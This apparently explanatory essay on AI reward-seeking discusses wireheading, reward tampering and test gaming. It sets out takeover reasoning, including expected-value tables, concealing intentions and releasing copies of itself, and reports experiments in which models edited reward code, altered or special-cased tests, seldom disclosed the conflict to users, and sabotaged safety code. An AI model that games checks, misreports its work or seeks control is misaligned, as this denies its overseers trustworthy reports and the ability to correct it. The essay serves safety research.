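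But an agent can care about the world even if its designers failed to give it the goal they intended. It might value flimsy clips, or Yudkowsky's molecular squiggles, and it would have no more use for a photograph than a true paperclip maximiser would. A goal has to be right in many respects to be safe, but it only has to refer to something beyond the measuring equipment to make the shortcut worthless. The defenders' dilemma leaves out the large set of cases in which the agent wants something real that nobody intended.

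### What a wireheaded agent still needs

Suppose an agent does value its reading and has found a way to raise it. The forum post *Artificial intelligence wireheading* describes the outcome that defenders of the theorem expect, in which the agent increases its reward number in a loop, stops responding to commands and loses interest in nearly everything else. It has in effect "bricked" itself and is useless to its engineers.

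Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, expect a much worse outcome. They compare the agent to a bear cub whose trainer rewards it with fish. Once the cub has grown into a grizzly, it realises it can take the fish from the trainer's hands, and it no longer has any reason to do tricks. An AI's reward is a number in a computer's memory. An agent that could overwrite that number would get the maximum reward at every time step, even when it couldn't find a way to do what people asked.

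It would then have to keep the number there. People who noticed the tampering might restore the old reward or turn off the computer, and the computer would also need electricity and replacement parts. Bengio and colleagues conclude that an agent maximising its reward until the end of time would have reason to take control of whatever that reward depends on, perhaps much of human society and its economy. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) suggests that stable wireheading could plausibly require control over all existing infrastructure. Cohen's argument about the display and the camera reaches a similar conclusion, and Ring and Orseau's reward seeker behaved like a pure survival agent once its box supplied the maximum reward.

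On this account, the danger starts before any tampering, because an agent that expects to tamper safely one day has a reason to survive until then, gather power and hide its intentions. In the meantime, it might do its job well only to avoid suspicion.

A wireheaded agent may even have more resources to devote to defence than a paperclip maximiser. The paperclip maximiser has to divide its wire and energy between making clips and protection, whereas an agent whose reading is already at the maximum has no other use for its resources.

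A bear that has eaten enough fish stops taking them, and the argument might fail if an AI would likewise stop once it had enough reward. Whether it would stop depends on how it adds up its rewards.

### The difference between 0.999 and 0.9999

Suppose the factory agent has locked the memory cell at 1, the highest possible reward. Each day, the lock survives with probability $p$. If it fails, the engineers regain control and the reading is 0 from then on. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the agent's expected total from tomorrow onwards is

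$$\sum_{k\ge 1}(\gamma p)^k=\frac{\gamma p}{1-\gamma p}$$

At present $p$ is 0.999. The agent could raise it to 0.9999 by seizing the factory and its power supply, but a failed attempt would leave the agent with nothing.

| Discount factor | Total if $p$ = 0.999 | Total if $p$ = 0.9999 | Chance of success needed for a takeover to be worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.91 | 8.99 | 99.1% |
| 0.99 | 89.99 | 98.02 | 91.8% |
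| 1 (no discounting) | 999 | 9,999 | 10.0% |

The agent in the top row has a short horizon. It gives little weight to the distant days on which the lock might fail, so it won't take even a 1% risk to strengthen the lock. For the agent in the bottom row, the same improvement makes the reading last ten times as long on average, so it will accept a 90% risk of losing everything. Bengio and colleagues' agent is like the one in the bottom row, because it adds up its rewards to the end of time.

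A short horizon protects people only while a takeover risks failure or involves a large loss. If the agent could seize the factory without any risk or loss, it would do so in every row of the table, because 8.99 is more than 8.91.

Bounded reward is another possible limit, but capping each day's reward isn't enough, because the agent in the table never gets more than 1 a day and still benefits from more days. The forum post *why just make an agent which cares only about binary rewards* considers an agent that cares only whether it gets a reward of 1, and so takes over only if that makes the 1 more likely. If people will give it the 1 with a probability of 0.999, it does better to leave them in control than to attempt a takeover with a 95% chance of success. Engineers can't create this agent just by limiting what the memory cell normally holds, because the agent might alter the cell to hold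 a million. They would have to make the agent's decision process treat any reward other than 0 or 1 as 0.

Even this agent would prefer a probability of 0.9999 to one of 0.999, just as the factory agent would rather recount its clips. "Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a superintelligence that wants only to paint one particular car red but could still build defences to stop anyone from ever painting it blue. An agent with many goals is no safer, because only one of them has to be impossible to satisfy completely. The comparison is slightly misleading for some reward maximisers, though, because the car has to stay red forever, while an agent that wants a single reward today has nothing to defend after that.

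An agent might also be indifferent to small gains in probability and regard 0.999 as good enough. It would then not strictly be an expected utility maximiser, but a maximiser with a small dislike of effort would behave in nearly the same way. It might leave the lock as it is, just as the factory agent stopped recounting its clips once each recount took more effort than it was worth. The laziness that Bach takes for granted would therefore also support the last premise, because an agent that always chose the easiest hack might not bother to fortify it.

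A lazy agent could still delegate the work, since making a copy of itself might take very little effort and the copies needn't be lazy. The forum post *reward button alignment* suggests that an AI that wants somebody to press its reward button might secretly release modified copies of itself to gather resources and power and help get the button pressed.

A competent reward maximiser would reject the seemingly easier option of editing its own beliefs so that it feels certain the reading is safe. It would have to evaluate this plan with its current beliefs, and so would predict that the engineers would be just as likely to break the lock after the edit and that it would be less prepared for them. This is much the same reason that a paperclip maximiser refuses to rewrite its goal.

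A wireheaded agent wouldn't necessarily kill anyone. It might judge that the safest plan was to build a spaceship and leave with its memory cell, since few people would bother to chase it. Bengio and colleagues call their takeover scenario speculative, and say only that the agent may have an incentive to disempower or eliminate people. But we shouldn't expect the agent to be harmless just because it will have what it wants. An agent with a long horizon would want its reading to last, and people would be one of the main threats to that.

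### Hackable rewards as a safety valve

If Bach is even partly right, it might be wise to leave rewards easy to hack. A machine becomes superintelligent only through long training and improvement. If it learns to hack its reward while it is only moderately clever, it may have no use for more intelligence. It would also be too weak to defend its hacked reward against the engineers, so the worst of Bengio and colleagues' scenario wouldn't apply yet. Easily hacked rewards would then act as a safety valve. Research that made agents unable or unwilling to tamper would remove this protection, so a little safety work might be more dangerous than none.

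Builders who wanted paperclips will switch off a machine that only holds a number at its maximum, fix the flaw and try again, much as Lenat did when Eurisko kept failing overnight. They have commercial reasons to do this even if nobody works on safety. Self-deception would therefore have to disable every new design, not just the first. If each design had a 90% chance of disabling itself harmlessly, the chance that ten in a row would do so is about 35%. The odds might also get worse with each repair, because the engineers would remove the easy hacks first and leave those that only a more capable agent could find.

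Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving an AI nearly the maximum reward for every task, rather than waiting for it to steal the reward. The developers would add a small bonus for good work, and the arrangement would hold as long as they didn't catch the AI undermining their control. This could require very little of them. An AI might want the developers to calculate a training update with a reward of 1, for example, and not care whether they ever used the updated model. Redwood Research compares such a desire to hunger, which can drive a decent person to steal but is easy to satisfy. Builders would have more reason to keep this arrangement than the safety valve, which relies on the AI stopping work, because a satisfied AI would ideally go on working from its other motives, such as a wish to help.

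The AI also has to trust the developers. Suppose that what they promise is worth 99% of the most it could get by taking over, and that it gets nothing if it tries and fails. It benefits from an attempt only if its chance of success is greater than 0.99 multiplied by its confidence that they will keep the promise. An AI that is 90% confident needs a chance of more than 89%, but an AI that is only 50% confident needs just under 50%. Redwood Research also warns that an AI may have more ambitious goals. Satisfying its desire for reward could leave it free to concentrate on those.

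Anders and Alex, in *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, suggest deliberately giving an AI a suitable desire before reinforcement learning, which might otherwise teach it a worse one. The name comes from the channel that lets excess water escape safely from a dam. The AI would want a high score on its current task and would believe its developers about how they were scoring it. In ordinary use, they would tell it that it would get the maximum score whatever it did, so it would no longer have a reason to cheat. This wouldn't work on a model that cheated purely out of habit, because there would be no desire to satisfy. A satisfied model might also give up too soon on difficult problems.

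Redwood Research doesn't expect its approach to work indefinitely. An AI vastly more powerful than people could be 99.9% sure of winning, and an offer worth 99% as much as winning wouldn't stop it. Such offers are most likely to work on a reward-seeker before it becomes superintelligent, while Bach's remark was about machines that already are.

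## Whether training gives an agent the goal it was trained on

An offer of reward only influences an AI that wants reward. AIXI wants reward by definition, and the other formal agents have the goals their inventors wrote into them. With a neural network, engineers instead choose a reward function and a training method, which adjusts the network's internal numbers until its behaviour earns high reward. The trained agent might want reward, what the engineers meant to reward, or something that accompanied reward during training. It might also have no real goal.

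### What reward does during training

Policy-gradient methods, which engineers use to train language models among other systems, adjust a policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. After each run through a task, it changes the policy by the rule

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t \big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

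$\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, or parameters, and $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. Moving the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ makes that action more likely. $G_t$ is the total reward from step $t$ onwards, and $b(s_t)$ is a baseline, typically the agent's average total reward from that situation onwards. The learning rate $\alpha$ scales the change.

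Reward appears in the training rule only as a multiplier. The rule makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the baseline and less likely if it turns out worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares this to learning from labelled examples, where the labels are the agent's own past actions, weighted by how well they turned out.

Suppose the factory agent makes one choice each morning, to bend wire or to hold up the photograph of 5,000 clips. Its policy has just two parameters, one for each action, and it chooses wire with probability $e^{\theta_{\text{wire}}}/(e^{\theta_{\text{wire}}}+e^{\theta_{\text{photo}}})$. For a policy of this kind, *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) gives the update after a reward of $R$ as

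$$\theta_{\text{chosen}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{chosen}} + \alpha\,(1-\pi_{\text{chosen}})(R-b) \qquad \theta_{\text{other}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{other}} - \alpha\,\pi_{\text{other}}\,(R-b)$$

Suppose both parameters start at 0, so each action has a probability of 50%. Let $\alpha$ be 1 and $b$ be 0, and let the reward be the camera's count in thousands. On the first day the agent bends wire and gets a reward of 1. This raises $\theta_{\text{wire}}$ to 0.5 and lowers $\theta_{\text{photo}}$ to −0.5, so the probability of bending wire rises to 73%. The photograph would have brought a reward of 5, but that doesn't affect the update, because the rule contains only the reward for the action the agent took.

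If the agent tries the photograph on the second day, the probability of that action rises from 27% to 99.8%. But if the photograph had started with a one-in-a-million chance, the agent would have had less than a 0.1% chance of trying it even once in 1,000 days. Training would almost certainly have produced an agent that bent wire every day, although another policy would have earned five times as much.

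Language models learn in much the same way. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the model writes answers, a second model scores them, and the training program adjusts the first model's parameters. In the simplest version, the program compares each score with a baseline, which is the average score in the batch. If four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, the average is 0.5, so the update makes the last answer more likely and the other three less likely.

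In Hutter's framework, the agent perceives its reward in every cycle. In the factory example, only the training program uses the reward, and the policy never receives it as an input. After training stops, the policy keeps choosing actions without any reward.

### Turner's two claims

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) uses this mechanism to argue that many people had misunderstood what reward is and mispredicted what trained agents would want.

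According to Turner, reward isn't a kind of utility function, because it changes a policy rather than ranking outcomes. Turner suggests calling it a "cognition-updater" to avoid the pleasant associations of the word "reward". Engineers often reward things they don't value. They might give the factory agent a little reward for picking up wire, just to help it learn, without wanting wire picked up for its own sake. One of the researchers behind an influential 2019 paper on learned optimisers replied in the comments that whether to call a reward function an "objective" was a matter of terminology, and that their paper already relied on the same understanding of training. That seems fair. Turner's point corrects a misleading way of talking, but it isn't enough by itself to predict how a trained agent will behave.

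Turner predicts that reinforcement learning won't produce agents that mainly value reward for its own sake. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward.

Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at those moments, so the updates strengthen tendencies related to them. Later, the robot learns what the button does. Turner sees no reason for it to press the button, since this would only make it more likely to press the button again. A robot that wanted rubbish put away would leave the button alone because it would foresee that pressing it would lead it to stop tidying, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people.

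Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward won't necessarily produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects.

Some reinforcement learning algorithms come with proofs that they will find the best policy for a given reward function. Turner thinks these proofs have little bearing on real agents. If they applied to people, anyone whose brain would respond strongly enough to a drug would be certain to go and get it, even from the other side of the world. The proofs assume thorough exploration, which a real agent can't do because trying every action once would probably kill it. The photograph with a one-in-a-million chance is a small example of the same gap between the proofs and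 real agents.

The essay originally described reward as strengthening whatever computations had led to it. This isn't true in general, because the update rule changes any parameter that can make the action more likely, whether or not that parameter contributed to the decision. Turner later revised the essay to describe reward as making certain actions more likely in certain situations. This correction somewhat weakens the argument about the robot, because we can't assume that an update strengthens only the thoughts the robot was having.

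Turner also expects intelligent agents to care about reward, but only as a weaker, secondary value. In a footnote, Turner admits that most people would probably rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure.

### Whether training would favour reward-seeking anyway

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments that if a system understands the world well, a policy that chooses whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to get more reward than one that tries to complete the task. Training should therefore favour the reward-seeking policy over time. The two would do equally well only if the reward function matched the task perfectly, which Christiano considered an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden similarly argued that a model trained on human ratings could almost always do slightly better by working out which answer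 the rater would score highest.

Suppose the factory's camera can't tell flimsy clips from strong ones. An agent that wants strong clips makes 1,000 a day. An agent that wants reward switches to thinner wire when the spool runs low, and makes 1,020. The update rule will gradually favour whatever produces the higher count. But an agent that wants as many clips in the bin as possible, flimsy or not, also makes 1,020, and so does an agent that merely has a habit of using thin wire when the spool is low. Christiano's argument is therefore good evidence that training pulls agents away from the intended objective, but weaker evidence that it makes them want reward.

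Steve Byrnes, another commenter, pointed out that other features of training, such as techniques that favour simpler solutions, could outweigh a small advantage in reward. If reward and task completion occur together in an agent's first few experiences, it might come to want either of them, or both to different degrees. Byrnes thought it would be hard to predict which.

### Agents that plan

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to "model-free" policy-gradient methods, which don't use an explicit model of what each action will lead to. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* distinguishes systems that learn habits that happen to bring reward from planning systems, which search for reward directly. The commenter puts AIXI and tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves, in the second group. Programs like AlphaGo combine the two, using learned habits to guide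 a search and then learning better habits from its results. Turner disputes that such a program as a whole aims at reward, because its search relies on an evaluation learned from past rewards.

Ordinary policy-gradient training can also produce an agent that adapts to reward on its own. A simple network without memory does not adapt in this way. If it is trained on a machine with two levers, one of which pays out more often, it learns to pull the better lever. If somebody swaps the payout rates after training, it keeps pulling the same lever indefinitely, even though the other one now pays out more often.

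A network with memory can do better if it receives its recent rewards as an input and trains on many machines whose levers sometimes swap. Suppose the good lever pays out 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the network initially assigns a 1% probability to the levers having swapped. Each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by four, because a failure is four times as likely if the levers have swapped. The odds rise from 1:99 at the start to 64:99 after three failures and 256:99 after four. A network that had learned to track those odds would change levers after the fourth failure, even though its parameters stayed fixed. REINFORCE can produce a network that models the machine without modelling the machine itself.

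This is a serious objection to any claim that policy-gradient training produces only habits. But like Cohen's video game example, it doesn't show that the network values reward for its own sake. Conversely, engineers often train a fast network to copy the decisions of a slow planner, and the copy may not plan at all.

### What Turner conceded in 2025

In December 2025, Turner reconsidered these arguments in the essay that distinguished specification gaming from pursuing reward for its own sake. Turner still held that reward isn't by definition an agent's target and that reward functions don't normally represent goals. The prediction about trained agents seemed to be holding up, since in one experiment a language model almost never tampered with its reward when it had the chance.

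But Turner withdrew one of the arguments for that prediction. The argument was that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in reinforcement learning to become an agent's main goal, and the agent wouldn't yet know what reward was at that stage. People fit this pattern, because they come to value friends and interests long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But language models first learn to predict enormous amounts of text, including text about reinforcement learning, so they already understand reward when reinforcement learning begins. If a model sometimes thinks about reward from the outset, reinforcement learning can strengthen that thinking.

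Turner gave two more reasons for considering reward-seeking more likely than before. Models may have learned from their training text the stereotype that clever AIs always pursue reward, and may act it out once they see themselves as clever AIs. Language models have also proved easier to steer than Turner expected, so a developer who wanted a reward-seeking model could probably get one by asking for it.

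Turner then made two predictions that future results could refute. One is that nobody will publish a result in which ordinary reinforcement learning produces a system that meets all of these conditions:

- When it has to choose between raising its reward signal and completing the task, it chooses the signal more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.
- Nobody told it to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so.
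- It tries to influence the signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

The other prediction is that, even if such a result appears, nobody will show that reinforcement learning alone caused it. Researchers could show this by repeating the result on a model that had never read about AI, by removing the stereotypes about badly behaved AI and finding that the behaviour remained, or by giving a convincing analysis of how the behaviour arose.

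These conditions are hard to meet. A model that chose every action by predicting what its grader would rate highly, but never interfered with the grader, wouldn't refute either prediction. Turner could therefore be right even if reward-seeking in Højmark and colleagues' sense became common.

### Learned optimisers

If an agent doesn't seek reward, it may still pursue some other goal just as single-mindedly. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how this could happen. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers aren't optimisers either, since training made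 them accurate but they do no searching themselves.

Training could also produce a network that does search, in which case there would be two optimisers. The training process, called the base optimiser, searches through possible networks and scores them by a base objective, such as reward. The network searches through possible actions and scores them by its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, after a Greek word for "below". Its objective is whatever the training process found that led to good performance, rather than one that somebody chose.

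Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door. In these mazes, an agent whose goal is to reach doors and one whose goal is to reach red things would get identical rewards. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the first would go to a door and the second to the furniture. The inner alignment problem, as they call it, is to make a network's internal objective match the training objective. The outer alignment problem is to make the training objective match what people want.

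"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines a mesa-optimiser by what happens inside the network, so behaviour alone can't show that a network is one. In a footnote, the paper assumes that search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, but says it isn't clear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for mismatched goals in trained agents. Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to avoid enemies and obstacles on its way through each level to a coin. During training, the coin was always by the wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it but still ran competently to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its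 skills in the new levels but used them for something other than the intended objective of getting the coin.

How often the agent gets the coin is weak evidence of whether the coin is its goal. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper about the same game, found that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. But a baseline agent that ignored the coin still collected it in 55.50% of levels, because the coin was often in its path. The standard agent may have collected the coin slightly more often only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

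Langosco and colleagues then examined the two parts of their agent, an "actor" that chose its moves and a "critic" that estimated future reward during training. The critic gave high estimates near the end of a level whether or not a coin was in view, and the highest when the agent was touching the end wall. To see whether the actor was also aiming for the wall, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. So the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right from the same reward, and neither had learned to value the coin.

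In other games, agents learned different substitute goals. The researchers trained one agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned the colour instead of the shape. Another agent got a reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying.

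More varied training largely fixed the problem with the coin. Putting it in a random place in 2% of training levels made a large difference. In a training set of 100,000 levels, that would be 2,000 in which running right differed from reaching the coin, so the update rule could favour one over the other. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

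The experiments show that an agent trained with a correct reward function can still fail to learn the intended goal, even in a simple game. As Langosco and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments don't show that the agents were mesa-optimisers, since a habit of moving right needs no search. The results also don't settle whether a more capable agent would seek reward, because the coin agent had no evident way to get reward except through the coin, and no reason to have a concept of reward.

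### The comparison with evolution

Natural selection favours organisms that leave many copies of their genes. It produced people, but many of them use contraception and few care how common their genes are. Hubinger and colleagues use this to illustrate learned optimisers, with evolution as the base optimiser and the human brain as the mesa-optimiser. Langosco and colleagues add that people pursue things like food and love, which were correlated with having descendants and easier to pursue. Contraception separates sex from reproduction, much as the researchers separated the coin from the end of the level.

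Turner uses the comparison to refute the claim that selecting for something always produces agents that want it, and it does refute that claim. It is less clear how much the comparison shows about AI. Hubinger and colleagues call it an evocative analogy that they don't expect to stand up to intense scrutiny. In the discussion of Turner's essay, Christiano considered it weak evidence, because a lot more seems to go on in human brains than a search for behaviour that earns high reward.

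Byrnes questioned whether evolution was the right comparison. People also learn during their lives, guided by the brain's reward signals, which respond to things like hunger, sex and friendship. If those signals correspond to an AI's reward, the relevant evidence is how far people pursue the signals themselves, rather than their use of contraception. That evidence is much more mixed, since some people become addicted to drugs while many others turn down pleasures that conflict with things they care about.

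Our ancestors could want food without understanding what it was for, but they couldn't want to spread their genes, because nobody had heard of genes. A language model, however, has learned about reward from text before its reinforcement learning starts. This difference led Turner to withdraw the argument about early training, and it makes evolution a less reassuring precedent for language models than for agents trained only on video games. Developers can also test a model, change its reward and retrain it within weeks, whereas evolution can't change a person who has decided not to have children.

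### Three motives for the same good work

*Fitness-Seekers* (Mallen, Redwood Research, 2026) identifies three families of motives that could lead an AI to do as well as possible in training. This classification comes from an earlier post, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. The model predicts what a given pattern of thinking would make an AI do, and then how much those actions would help the pattern keep influencing the AI after deployment.

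A fitness-seeker's ultimate goal is to do well by the standards of training, such as by getting reward or being chosen by the developers for release. A schemer wants to be chosen only as a means to something else, such as the power to pursue a long-term goal after release. Mallen's third family consists of "kludges", patchworks of narrower drives that together produce high-scoring behaviour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* gives the examples of writing expected test answers directly into a program and flattering the user.

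Imagine three factory agents that each put 1,020 clips in the bin every day. One wants the number in the memory cell to be high. Another wants the owners to put it in charge of all their factories, where it could make something else. The third likes to keep its machines running, dislikes tangled wire, and switches to thin wire when the spool is low. The owners couldn't tell them apart from the daily count. The first two could be narrow optimisers of something other than paperclips, while the third might not be maximising any single quantity.

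### What a training record can show

Good performance in training does rule out some goals. Suppose that before training, an engineer gives a 15% chance to an agent that seeks reward, 5% to one with a hidden long-term goal, 40% to one with a patchwork of drives that would score well, and 40% to one with any of various goals that would score poorly. If the agent then performs perfectly, the last possibility is ruled out, and the other three rise to 25%, 8% and 67%. But the hidden goal is still a third as likely as reward-seeking, because either would have produced the same perfect performance. More training of the same kind can't change that ratio, just as a longer history couldn't help Cohen's agent decide between the display and the camera.

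The engineer's starting estimates therefore matter a great deal, and they can't come from the scores. The coin experiment suggests that agents tend to learn whichever substitute is easiest, and Turner's concession suggests that a language model could acquire reward as a goal more easily than a game-playing agent could. Neither gives anything like a precise probability.

Engineers can learn more from situations in which the possible goals lead to different actions, as when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin. OpenAI applied this idea to language models by making them choose between what they believed a grader rewarded and what another authority wanted. Agents with hidden goals are the hardest to identify this way, because they have a reason to recognise the test and pass it. The better an agent is at telling tests from ordinary use, the less a good result reveals about its goal.

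## Whether language models pursue, tamper with or ignore their reward

Language models sometimes cheat on the tasks people give them, and they could do so for different reasons. A model may be seeking reward, or training may have given it a habit of finishing tasks by any means, which it follows without considering a grader. Changing the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards should distinguish the two, because only a reward-seeker would change its behaviour in response. Earlier experiments mostly measured how often models cheat, but some later ones also changed what the models believed.

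### Tampering with the reward code

In June 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether a model that had learned small dishonesties would go on to larger ones. Their paper, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, describes training a Claude model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. In the first, it could score well by agreeing with the user's politics. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. The researchers then gave the model a task in which it could edit the code that computed its own reward.

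The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of those trials, it also altered tests that might have exposed the change. Turner gives 8 in about 33,000, close to the count of seven. A comparison model without the ladder training never edited its reward in 100,000 trials.

These numbers give little support to the idea that the model seeks reward. A model that mainly pursued high reward could have edited the reward code in every trial, but this one almost never did. A habit of finishing tasks doesn't explain the rare exceptions, because editing the reward code didn't complete any task. Practice at milder cheating seems to have made tampering slightly more likely, even though the researchers never rewarded the model for tampering.

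### Tests that models can cheat on

Milder cheating was much more common. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) focuses on OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. On one task from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, o3 eventually cheated in every one of METR's runs. It cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench as on HCAST, METR's larger collection of mainly software tasks. METR saw similar behaviour in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

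METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to exploit and may have prompted the model to try. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software. These differences don't establish why o3 cheated. A visible scoring function would help a reward-seeker find out what earns points, but it would also give a model with a habit of finishing tasks more ways to finish them.

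Models released since then still cheat on tasks they can't complete honestly. For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In one task, the program had to recognise palindromes, ignoring spaces and punctuation, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The researchers told each model to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, and said that a task counted as accepted once all the tests passed. A model could pass all five only by changing the tests or adding an exception for the faulty one.

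Five models each attempted every task six times, under different conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. The three models that cheated recognised the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time, but clearly reported it to the user only 27% of the time.

In half the runs, Ozer and Nti included a note that a human auditor would review every change to the files. They found no reliable effect of this note after correcting for the number of comparisons they made. But when the instructions included a sentence saying that the specification took priority over any test that contradicted it, seven models, including two added later, cheated in none of 280 runs.

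This change is evidence against a simple habit of passing the tests by any means, because such a habit would have persisted after the extra sentence was added. It is weaker evidence about reward-seeking, because the sentence made clear what the user wanted but also gave the models reason to think that a grader would reward following the specification. They could have changed their behaviour to do what the user wanted or to get the reward.

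### How learned cheating spreads

A model that learns to cheat on programming tasks may also behave badly elsewhere. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment on this. They taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training where those cheats would work. Once the model had learned to cheat, it did worse on unrelated tests of honesty and safety. For example, when asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the project in 12% of trials.

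The researchers largely prevented this spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. It went on cheating, but was much less likely to misbehave elsewhere. Since both versions of the model cheated and earned reward for it, the reward alone can't explain why only one of them changed so much. It seems to have mattered whether the model learned to cheat as something forbidden or as something its trainers allowed.

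*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models trained on overt cheating come to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task. It describes giving models permission to cheat as only a partial remedy, because this narrows the gap between what trainers reward and what they want but can still have bad effects in other situations. The sabotage fits neither a desire for reward nor a habit of finishing tasks, since it brought the model no reward and completed no task.

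### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

One way to test whether a model is reward-seeking is to state in the prompt what a grader wants and check whether the model complies. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tried this and found that models often recognised the test. In one run, a model reasoned that graders would reward it for siding with users, so it gave the answer that a model that cares about users would give.

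They therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it further on invented memos, news articles, academic papers and other documents that treated a false claim as fact. The documents described what a grader rewards but never showed an AI acting on this information, because the model might then have just copied that behaviour.

Changing only a model's belief about what the grader rewards was not enough to show whether the model was trying to please the grader. If a model learns that the grader rewards a certain programming style and then starts to use it, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law favoured one style, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style.

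The researchers solved this by setting the grader against somebody else. They trained two copies of the same model. One learned that the grader $G$ wants a feature $f$ while another authority $D$, such as users or the developer, wants the opposite, $\neg f$. The other copy learned the reverse. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies produce the feature:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

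One copy of the factory agent might believe that the counting software favours silver clips and the owners prefer copper, while another copy believes the reverse. If the first makes silver clips on 80% of days and the second on 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in favour of the software. If both make silver clips on 60% of days, the gap is 0, as we would expect from a habit. A negative gap would mean that the agent follows the owners' preference. A gap of 0 is hard to interpret, though, because the agent might not have absorbed the documents, or might not have remembered them while it worked.

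Percentages also make some changes look too small. A model that already uses a style 90% of the time can increase its use by at most ten percentage points. Højmark and colleagues therefore also report the gap in log-odds, where the log-odds of a rate $R$ are $\ln\big(R/(1-R)\big)$. A rise from 50% to 90% is a gap of 2.2, and a rise from 90% to 99% is 2.4.

In most tests, the features were three choices of programming style with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers tested the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, which they included as an authority that models were unlikely to give much weight to. They generated about 4,600 documents for each belief.

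### Checks on the grader gap

Højmark and colleagues first tested their method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one version to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership, so they knew what the method should find. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think this version had learned its training goal less thoroughly than the others, and point out that the original model already favoured the grader.

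They then tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat by rewarding them for programs that passed automatic tests. Both had learned to interfere with the tests instead of solving the problems. The table shows the average grader gap for one of the style choices on short programming tasks.

| Model | Gap before training to cheat | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
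| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

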